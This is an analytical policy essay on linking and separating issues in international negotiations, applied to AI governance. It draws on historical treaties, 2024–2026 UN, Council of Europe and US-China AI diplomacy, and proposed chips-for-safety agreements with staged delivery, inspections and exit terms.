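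Countries without nuclear weapons have had little leverage to enforce this promise. They could threaten to leave, but their neighbours might then leave too, which would make many of them less safe. They had a better opportunity in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and members had to decide whether to extend it. The members agreed to extend it indefinitely, alongside a stronger review process, a programme of disarmament steps and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The extension took effect at once, but the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the programme called for by 1996, is still not in force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Renewing the treaty for fixed periods would have left the nuclear-weapon states with something to lose each time they delayed.

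Complaints about civilian technology are more mixed. Many members have received reactors, training or medical equipment. But technology for producing reactor fuel can also produce material for bombs, so sharing it makes it easier for members to break their promise not to acquire weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not joined the treaty, but the test alarmed the countries that exported nuclear technology, and they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. Some developing countries regard these restrictions as a breach of the bargain. The suppliers point out that the treaty makes the right to technology conditional on keeping the promise not to acquire weapons.

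The Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its own position in 2008, when it exempted India from a rule that limited nuclear trade with countries that did not accept inspections of all their facilities. India gained much of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty.

About 190 countries have nevertheless joined the treaty. It is hard to tell how many joined because of the package. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection, and others had no prospect of building nuclear weapons or mainly wanted their neighbours to renounce them. For these countries, the promises of technology and disarmament may have made the treaty easier to defend at home without determining whether they joined.

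### When joining and removing issues helped

Linking issues helped most when the two sides valued different things and each controlled what the other wanted. Coastal countries could accept free navigation in return for resources, and developing countries could accept patent rules in return for textile exports. A wide agenda alone did not produce such trades. The Doha trade round had one, but by 2008 few of the leading members expected to gain enough from it to justify their hardest concession.

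Removing an issue helped for a different reason in each case. Governments renegotiated seabed mining separately because it was an obstacle to a convention whose other parts most of them liked. Most governments liked the customs reform agreement itself but could not adopt it while it was tied to farming. Both cases fit Sebenius's account of how dropping an issue can make agreement possible.

The cases also suggest checking what a government can obtain without signing. The United States used the navigation rules without joining the Law of the Sea Convention, and India obtained nuclear trade without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments had more reason to accept the Uruguay Round agreements because they would have lost their access to the largest markets if they refused. Shared compute could give governments a similar reason to join an AI agreement, although under proposals modelled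 on nuclear institutions, chips would carry the same risk of misuse as reactors.

### Why three histories cannot give a success rate

These three cases are famous partly because they produced important treaties, and other cases would give a different impression. In 1948 governments signed a charter for an International Trade Organization that covered employment, investment and commodities as well as tariffs. The US Congress never approved it, and the narrower GATT survived. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about inspections for underground nuclear tests. In 1963 they set underground tests aside and within weeks banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both examples favour smaller agreements, but they are as selective as the three cases above.

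Three cases would be too few to show much even if they had been chosen at random. If packages succeeded half the time, three randomly chosen ones would all succeed one time in eight. The histories are also not independent, since the same governments took part in all of them. The new seabed terms and the Uruguay agreements both date from 1994, shortly after the Cold War ended and while many countries were opening their markets. Those changes may have helped both negotiations, however their packages were structured.

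It is also unclear what should count as success. A large majority of countries adopted the law of the sea package in 1982, but the main industrial countries did not accept it until 1994, and the United States has still not ratified it.

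## AI diplomacy so far: issues joined, separated and left out

Governments have negotiated about AI for only a few years, but their early agreements can already show whether they are trading concessions. Good evidence would be a text that makes one promise depend on another, an official describing the terms as a trade, or a government withholding cooperation on one issue after failing to get its way on another. Two issues appearing in the same announcement is much weaker evidence, because leaders tend to announce all their agreements together.

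### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by the United States, that encouraged governments to make AI systems "safe, secure and trustworthy". In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed without a vote, and the United States and China each sponsored the other's resolution. The American text had more than 120 sponsors and the Chinese one more than 140.

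Between March and July 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. They could have been trading support for the American resolution on safety for support for the Chinese one on capacity building, but each probably agreed separately. A government would want something in return only if it disliked the other's resolution, and neither had much to dislike. Both resolutions are non-binding, and neither limits AI or creates a fund.

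The two texts also overlapped. The American text already called for help for poorer countries, and the Chinese text repeated much of the language about safety. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds a similar pairing of opportunities and risks in AI documents from many organisations. If there was an exchange, it probably took place within each text, as in most EU Council bargaining, because drafters who wanted many sponsors included something for each group. China's support in March may have made Washington more willing to support the Chinese text in July, but there is no sign that either government made its support conditional.

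The Chinese text touched on one real dispute by calling for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which Beijing could cite against American chip controls. The United States sponsored the text and kept the controls, which shows that sponsorship required little of Washington. The resolutions are also weak evidence about vetoes, because no country has one in the General Assembly.

### Leaving out the military

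Both resolutions applied only to non-military AI, as did the General Assembly's decision in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the dialogue's first session, with the panel's first report to inform them.

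Leaving out the military probably made consensus easier, since countries with large armed forces would have had more to object to. Separate talks on military AI have gone worse. In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a call to action from the first international conference on responsible military AI. At the third, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

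That comparison is rough, because American policy had changed in the meantime. The same month, the United States also voted against appointing the members of the civilian scientific panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. The Trump administration objected to any UN role in governing AI, so leaving out weapons did not address its objection or win its support.

The exclusion also limits what governments can trade later. A country that cares most about autonomous weapons cannot offer a concession on civilian AI in return for military restraint if the forum may not discuss it. Natorski describes governments adding AI to the agendas of existing organisations or creating new bodies for it. Either way, a forum's mandate can separate the issues before bargaining starts.

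### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, a convention that covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence. Excluding it was hardly a concession, because the organisation's 1949 statute already put defence outside its remit. National security was more open to negotiation. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

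The hardest dispute was about private companies. The United States, with support from Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom, wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a country chose to include companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted it to cover both. Under the compromise, every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

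The Europeans accepted weaker rules to get wider membership. This was not a package deal, because the United States offered only its participation and made no concession on a second issue. The compromise resembles the exceptions that win over reluctant governments in the EU Council. The EU also gave up relatively little, since its own AI Act would regulate companies that sell AI systems in the EU whatever the convention required.

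The United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. But a country isn't bound by a treaty's obligations until it ratifies, and the administration that signed left office four months later. The Europeans could not easily withdraw their concession, because the weaker wording was already in the treaty. Much the same happened with the law of the sea, where developing countries rewrote the mining terms and the US Senate still did not consent to ratification.

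The public record of these talks is incomplete. In early 2023, at the request of the United States, the negotiators moved the drafting into a group that excluded civil society observers. Governments may have made trades there that nobody has reported.

### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the US delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get export controls lifted. The United States wanted to discuss only the risks, but China wanted to link them to export controls, and the talks made little progress.

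That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that China had resisted saying so in public. The United States had adopted a similar policy the month before, so it gave up almost nothing by making the promise, which didn't require an exchange.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed this in interviews, though the White House had not yet announced it.

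In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. But when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September, they also discussed tariff cuts (Lawder and Slodkowski, 2026, *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*).

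The Washington summit later that week produced the best-documented result. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China confirmed the channel in its own statement, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what either side would have to report. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

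Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent described a more practical agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Accounts after the meeting were vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC both countries favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

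China's official account differs. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article doesn't mention military AI or chips. The White House had said in September that both countries would use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

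Bessent may still have been right, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. But a promise that only one side describes is a poor basis for an exchange, because the other side can later deny having made it. On the practical agenda, neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor Xinhua's article mentions shared tests or a working alert line, though officials may have made progress on both in private.

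### Conditional terms or joint announcements

At all three meetings, the leaders dealt with AI alongside other business.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Other business |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a dialogue | New boards for trade and investment |
| Washington, September | The dialogue and an incident channel | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal, a two-month extension of the trade truce, military crisis communications |
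| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, by American accounts | Farm purchases, tariffs, an action plan for stable relations |

None of the published terms makes the AI results depend on the rest, and nothing suggests that China would close the incident channel if the tariff cuts fell through. The September fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the channel and the coal purchases as separate outcomes. On rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, it says only that the two countries are still working on American concerns about shortages.

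The new American chip rule provides a rough test of whether Beijing had made cooperation on AI safety conditional on access to chips. The US government announced the rule on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. If Beijing had set that condition, this was an obvious moment to cancel the talks or refuse any joint position. Instead Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. The test isn't conclusive, because the results fell short of the agenda Bessent had described. China may have held something back in response to the rule, or the two sides may have needed more time.

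The United States and China do make conditional exchanges on other subjects. In July 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States had included renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in a trade deal to restore supplies of rare-earth magnets. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, China agreed to suspend new controls on rare earths for a year. The United States suspended for a year its rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. DigiChina's *Forum* describes the Beijing summit as a further step in this mutual de-escalation.

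These exchanges show that Washington is willing to bargain with export controls, even those on AI hardware. However, it has used them to get minerals rather than commitments on AI safety. The exchanges also resembled threats, since each side was mostly giving back something it had recently taken away. Such deals are easier to enforce than a limit on AI training would be, because customs data soon show whether the magnets are arriving, and either government can restore its controls if the other cheats.

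Separate deals on other issues may also leave negotiators with less to trade for concessions on AI. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng quotes, suggested that the two countries might start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chip controls, and that early results could build trust. Trump wants larger farm sales, especially after his party's losses in the midterm elections. But if China agrees to buy more American crops in a separate deal, it can no longer offer those purchases in exchange for concessions on chips. The tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce were still unsettled after Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, they would probably be left for another Trump-Xi meeting, in Miami in mid-December.

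### Chips for safety

US and Chinese officials have mostly kept chip controls separate from AI safety in 2026. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in May that the two countries "did not talk about chip export controls" in Beijing. He also said it was up to China whether to approve purchases of H200 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent made his proposal for incident alerts in September without putting chip controls on the agenda.

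The United States may have made an unannounced concession. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* contrasts Greer's statement with a Reuters report that Washington had cleared H200 sales to several Chinese companies after the meeting. If this was part of a trade, it is hard to see what the United States received in return on AI, since China had promised only to talk.

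China has also pressed the link less than it did in Geneva. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence on chips in May partly to Beijing's growing self-sufficiency, and Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) notes that China was itself restricting imports of American chips. Yet Xi reportedly asked for looser controls at the September summit. He may have raised them as a trade grievance, without offering cooperation on AI safety in return.

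Some American analysts want to keep export controls out of AI safety talks with China. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reach a similar conclusion, although MacCarthy, unlike Carnegie, considers the controls outdated. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks.

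Their approach suits subjects where both countries gain from cooperating, such as preventing accidents. Neither needs compensation for learning a better way to test a model. The approach would not produce a limit on training or on publishing dangerous models, because a government that loses from such a limit would get nothing in return.

Bessent has connected chips and safety in another way. According to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, he told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is now. He did not say how much of that lead depended on export controls. But if the controls preserve the lead and the lead makes China willing to talk, then selling more chips in return for a safety agreement would weaken the American position in later talks.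 Others cited in the article worry that tighter controls could antagonise China and endanger the dialogue. The November talks went ahead despite the new rule, which is some evidence against that worry, but only from one meeting.

### Congress as another veto player

A package that includes chips may soon need the consent of Congress as well as the president. MacCarthy describes three measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and a fourth that the House of Representatives has already passed separately. They would affect a bargain in different ways:

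- **The AI Overwatch Act** would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling. This adds no veto player, and could make a bargain easier to verify.
- **The MATCH Act** would press American allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. A package that offered China such equipment might then need the cooperation of the countries that make it.
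- **The Remote Access Security Act**, the separate House bill, would give the Commerce Department more authority over the rental of chips abroad. It would strengthen the executive branch and add no veto.

None of the four had become law by mid-November. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries both appeared to support the Senate's chip measures, so the Democratic victory in the midterms may have little effect on the measures' chances of passing. The House and Senate still had to agree on a single text of the defence bill. Trump could veto it, but Congress overrode his December 2020 veto of an earlier defence bill.

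The strength of Congress's veto depends on the final wording of the AI Overwatch Act. The version that a House committee approved in January 2026 follows the procedure for foreign arms sales, which Congress has never successfully used to stop a sale. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing advanced chips for China, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution blocking the sale. But the president could veto that resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so a president could go ahead with the support of just over a third of either one.

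A ban written into law would be a much stronger constraint. Members of Congress have proposed one on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Unless the ban let the president grant exceptions, a deal that included those chips would need a new law, which takes a majority in the House and usually 60 of the 100 senators. Opponents could then block the deal with 41 senators, instead of the 67 they would need under the arms-sales procedure.

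Congress's veto adds a constraint beyond the president's only if the two want different things, and judging by their records, they do. Trump approved H200 sales for a fee, while leaders of both parties in Congress want tighter controls. Congress would therefore block some packages that Trump and Xi both preferred to the status quo. Similarly, in the spatial models, adding a third government with different interests can leave no package that all three prefer to the status quo.

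The new veto would also make it harder for both sides to deliver at the same time. If inspectors entered Chinese data centres on the day a deal was signed, China would have made its concession while Congress could still block the chips. The president could reduce this risk by notifying Congress before signing, but opponents would then have a month to attack the terms. A later Congress could also ban the chips again.

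The constraint has one advantage for an American negotiator, who can tell China that Congress will accept nothing less than a strict safety commitment. This might win better terms if China believes it and still has something to gain from a deal. Beijing already restricts the H200 chip, so China may have too little to gain from it for the tactic to work.

The president can set up an incident channel without asking Congress to change export law. This gives the White House a practical reason to keep chips out of the AI talks, even if a larger bargain would benefit both countries more.

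## Proposed AI packages tested against the evidence

Researchers have drafted more detailed AI packages than governments have. Their proposals differ in what the United States and China would exchange, and some involve no exchange.

### What each side would give and receive

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the most direct trade of chips for safety rules. An international AI agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Importing countries would accept monitoring of their largest training runs in exchange for chips, and exporting countries would forgo some sales in exchange for assurance about what others were training.

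Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies and exclude China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to chip controls and fears of espionage. China could still qualify for chips later by complying. In 2024, complying looked like a way for China to escape controls that cut off all advanced chips, but the US now licenses some sales with no safety condition, so the offer is worth less to China.

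The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would include the United States and China from the start. Each would stop training above the limit and, within 120 days, place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in facilities open to inspection. Each would gain assurance that the other had stopped. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment.

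*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers could train above a compute threshold if they submitted to audits by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The United States and China would both have to join, and each would give and receive the same thing.

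Benefit sharing is aimed mainly at countries that do not lead in AI, which would accept common rules in return for technology, computing resources or a place in a joint project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies serve poorly. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose giving member countries a share in the benefits of jointly developed AI and some influence over its direction. A 2025 analysis by Claire Dennis and colleagues, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggests that sharing may also appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market.

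MacCarthy and Schonander recommend the most modest package, a technical exchange that leaves out export controls. If Washington relaxed those controls during the talks, that would be a separate decision, and it would receive no safety commitment in return.

The table applies the same four tests to each proposal, given the two governments' public positions in late 2026.

| Proposal | Would both powers prefer it to the status quo? | Do priorities differ enough for a trade? | Whose consent does it add? | Can delivery be staged and a breach detected? |
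|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and chips agreement (Belfield) | Doubtful, since Washington rejects international controls | Only if Beijing wants newer chips badly enough | Allies that make chips and equipment | Yes for chip sales, less surely for secret training |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | No | Not yet, since neither power is asking for a training limit | Congress, and in practice Taiwan and the Netherlands | Yes for chips, but small hidden clusters are hard to find |
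| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Possibly, if both expect few pauses | It includes no trade | The US Senate, if it is a formal treaty | Audits can start early, but each side must trust the other's auditors |
| Benefit sharing | Possibly | Yes, but mostly with poorer countries | Depends on who gets a vote | Yes |
| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Probably | It needs no trade | Nobody | Yes, and there is little to breach |

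### Why the larger packages lack consent

The draft treaty's main difficulty is that its concessions are lopsided. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would cede the American lead in AI. It would also give China easier access to American chips. In return, the United States would get a halt to dangerous training, which its government does not currently seek. A president who came to fear advanced AI might think this a very good bargain, but Washington would then be signing to get the halt, and the chip access would be a bonus for China.

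Scher and colleagues also sketch a more gradual route. The two powers would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would set up communication channels and notify each other before large training runs. Binding limits would come only in later stages. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. It is weak evidence that the later stages would succeed, because neither government had to give up any training to get it.

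The conditional treaty could be easier to accept because the two governments disagree about the danger. Suppose Government B would lose 10 units of value from a pause. B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that audits will require one, while Government A puts the chance at 50 per cent. B expects to lose only 0.5 units under the conditional treaty, compared with 10 under an unconditional halt, and A still expects a good deal of protection. A small concession on compute might be enough to persuade B to agree.

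If an audit found a danger, B would then face the full cost of 10 and have a strong reason to dispute the result. It could probably find grounds, since small changes to a test's wording can alter a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country. The United States and China would then each have to rely on the other's auditors for those results. When the paper was written in 2025, China had no official institute, though five organisations together did similar work.

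Any package that includes chips also depends on the countries that make them. Belfield lists the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that only one company supplies some steps of production. Taiwan is an especially awkward case because Beijing does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The producer countries would not necessarily block a deal. The Dutch government, for example, would probably welcome looser export controls if it wanted its equipment maker to sell more, but might not if it feared Chinese military power.

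Poorer countries have less to bargain with. Belfield points out that many benefit-sharing agreements are exchanges, such as the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide genetic resources receive a share of the benefits. Poorer countries might similarly trade data for training AI, and rich countries might also pay to prevent misuse of AI elsewhere. Belfield leaves open how much leverage this provides. Benefit sharing could reduce the number of countries where developers might escape the rules, but it gives the United States and China little to offer each other.

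### Chips for a verified limit, step by step

Suppose Washington did want a training limit and offered newer chips to get it. The exchange would take five steps:

1. The governments agree which chip sales count as a concession. Sales that Washington already licenses should not.
2. Both declare the chips they already have, including Chinese-made ones. If inspectors checked only the American chips, China could use Huawei's for prohibited training.
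3. Washington allows a first batch of chips to go to declared facilities.
4. Inspectors check that both sides are keeping to the limit.
5. Washington releases the next batch, or stops if China has broken the limit.

Finding undeclared chips in the second step is difficult when the sites are small. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They also estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips would reach it in about 12 days, so a government could finish a prohibited run before anybody found the site.

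Larger violations would be much easier to catch. The same 1,000 chips would take more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a government that wanted to finish sooner would have to use a cluster too big to hide. This helps only if the most dangerous models continue to need that much computation.

The draft also gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approves the visit by consensus. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own site. A veto would look suspicious, and both governments would keep watching with satellites and other intelligence. But suspicion would give one side weaker grounds than proof for deciding whether to stop delivering chips.

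The main imbalance is in the third step, because the United States can't easily recall chips once they are in China, while China can abandon a promise to limit training at any time. Delivering the chips in batches helps at first. In an invented example, Government A plans four batches, each worth 3 to Government B. Each batch also adds 2 to what B could gain by breaking the limit, because a larger cluster can train a stronger model.

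| Batches delivered | B's gain from breaking the limit | Value to B of batches still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |

B complies after the first two batches but would cheat after the third. If A foresees this, it will withhold the third batch, which leaves B no reason to comply after the second, and so on back to the first. The same happens whenever both sides know which delivery will be the last.

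Belfield's argument about chips suggests a remedy. New generations make old chips uncompetitive within months or years, so a country has to keep buying to stay at the frontier. Suppose each batch is useful for two years and A delivers one every year with no final date. B then never has more than two useful batches, and its gain from cheating never exceeds 4. If B values next year's delivery at 60 per cent of one today, all future deliveries together are worth 4.5 to B, so it complies.

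That margin is small. If Chinese chips improved enough that each American batch was worth only 2 to B, future deliveries would be worth 3, and B would cheat. Beijing already restricts chip imports to avoid dependence, and a package that worked only while China remained dependent would give it another reason to replace American chips quickly.

Beijing would probably value chipmaking equipment most, so offering it might win a larger concession. But equipment suits staged delivery much less well, because it is among the hardest offers for Washington to take back. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because it can produce new chips for many years, even after a country has left the agreement.

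China would also take a risk. If it obeyed the limit for a year and Congress then banned further chip sales, China could resume training but could not recover the lost time. Smaller, more frequent exchanges would limit both sides' losses, though each batch of chips would still have to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile.

### Rented chips and controls inside chips

If Chinese companies rented chips in data centres abroad, the supplier could cut off their access after a breach without having to recall the chips. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their customers and report how much computation each customer uses. This would help reveal a large training run without an inspection in China.

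However, cutting off access cannot recall a model that the customer has already trained and copied. Rental also does nothing about chips inside China, and Beijing would have to accept that a foreign company could monitor or stop important Chinese projects. Moving the data centres to a third country might reassure both sides. Scher and colleagues suggest this to make withdrawal harder, because the host could seize the equipment if a member left the agreement. But the host would need to be neutral, and both willing and able to resist pressure from two much stronger powers. It might also become another veto player in the package.

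Controls inside the chips could work even after delivery. Belfield describes a chip that needs regular digital permission to keep running, so the supplier could stop it by withholding permission. Another design would limit how fast chips communicate with one another. Training a large model currently requires much faster connections than running one, so these chips could serve users without being much good for training. This design fits a limit on training well, but Beijing has reportedly wanted American chips for training.

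Beijing would also worry that an American design contained a hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie take this worry seriously, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose putting two security processors in each device, one designed by each side, and locking the device if the two disagree. Neither side could then cheat by secretly altering its own processor, and the extra cost might be modest. But a government could still program its processor to disagree and so shut down the other side's chips.

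Inspectors would also need to check that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining a random sample, perhaps one in every thousand. Inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered device if a government had altered 1,000, but only about a 10 per cent chance if it had altered 100. Sampling therefore gives some protection against secret large-scale training, which needs many altered chips, but much less against the theft of a powerful model, for which one altered device might be enough.

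None of this would control chips that companies bought before the new designs existed, so governments would have to register those chips and monitor them until they became obsolete. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 estimate, expect secure controls to take another two to five years to develop, although cruder ones might be ready sooner. Any deal before then would have to rely mainly on in-person inspections of data centres.

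A final problem is who would decide to switch chips off. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council could disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance, but it acts by consensus, so a country suspected of cheating could block the decision to disable its own chips. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters. This would make the threat of a shutdown credible, but either country could shut off the other's clusters by mistake or during an unrelated crisis. A government may reasonably accept some cheating rather than give a rival that power.

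### How the terms for leaving affect the decision to join

A government unsure how AI will develop will want to know how it could leave an agreement. Finke argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that governments are less likely to join an agreement, and more likely to violate it, if it leaves them too little control over their own policy. His recommendations differ sharply from the draft treaty's.

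| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years |
| Grounds for leaving early | Extraordinary events that threaten supreme national interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties on leaving | Remove or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None proposed |
| If members cannot agree to lift the limit | The limit continues | It ends, unless they agree to extend it by two years |

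Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, so members that waited much longer might lose their lead. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a set of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

Leaving would have far worse consequences under the draft treaty. A country that withdrew would lose its means of training advanced AI, and the remaining members could use sabotage or even military strikes if it then pursued superintelligence. This should deter a government from joining, collecting chips and leaving. It may also deter a cautious government from joining at all, and it seems very unlikely that either the United States or China would hand over its chips because a treaty required it.

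In an invented example of this trade-off, Government B expects to gain 4 from a package if conditions stay favourable, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they will turn bad. If it could not leave, it would lose 20 in bad conditions, so its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8, and it would refuse to join. If it could leave and limit that loss to 3, its expected payoff would be 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = +2.6, and it would sign.

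Government A may oppose the same clause. Suppose A gains 4 if B stays and loses 10 if B leaves with the chips. At a 20 per cent chance of departure, A expects to gain 1.2. At 40 per cent, it expects to lose 1.6 and refuses. An exit clause that persuades B to join can therefore lead A to refuse. Renting the chips or delivering them in stages would reduce this conflict, because B could still leave freely but would take less with it.

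Finke also suggests letting governments sign before they agree on what counts as safe, since settling that first could prevent agreement. During the five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions under which governments could safely relax the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The governments would make the final decision themselves, because Finke expects them to resist handing it to a council of experts.

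The drawback is that the limit disappears after five years unless the governments agree on the conditions or an extension. A government that never liked the limit need only wait, and could demand new concessions for renewing it. Companies might also spend the final year preparing for a burst of training. The draft treaty's term is unlimited, so a government that wants to lift the limit needs the other's consent. This makes the limit harder to undo than in Finke's version, but the treaty is also harder to sign.

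Past treaties suggest that even strict exit terms only weakly constrain a major power. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date and allowed withdrawal only for extraordinary events, but the United States left in 2002 to build missile defences. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. That might make the agreement look firmer, but a government that badly wanted to leave could still break it.

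### Exemptions that secure a deal but weaken it

Negotiators can often make a limit acceptable by exempting whatever a government most wants to protect. In the earlier example of a training limit joined to a compute pool, Government B vetoes the package if it loses 7 from the limit. If a military exemption reduces that loss to 2 and lowers Government A's gain from the limit from 6 to 3, the package gives A a net gain of 1 and B a net gain of 4, so both accept.

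These payoffs measure what the governments want, which may differ from what makes people safer. A might still gain 3 because the limit slows B's commercial companies, even if the most dangerous systems are military and therefore exempt. The exemption could even increase the danger if researchers and chips barred from large civilian models moved to military projects, which outsiders find harder to observe.

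Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would ideally cover military models, but they insist more firmly on including the United States and China. This priority makes sense only if a treaty without military models would still cover much of the risk. It might today, because private companies train many of the most advanced models, but it would cover less if governments took over training them.

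The draft treaty contains a smaller concession. Military and intelligence facilities would have to obey the training limit, but they could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Secret military training would still be a violation. But checks would be lightest where governments have the strongest reasons to cheat, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members may think the difference unfair. Negotiators could also exempt military use of existing models, so that armed forces keep the tools they already have, while still limiting the training of more powerful ones.

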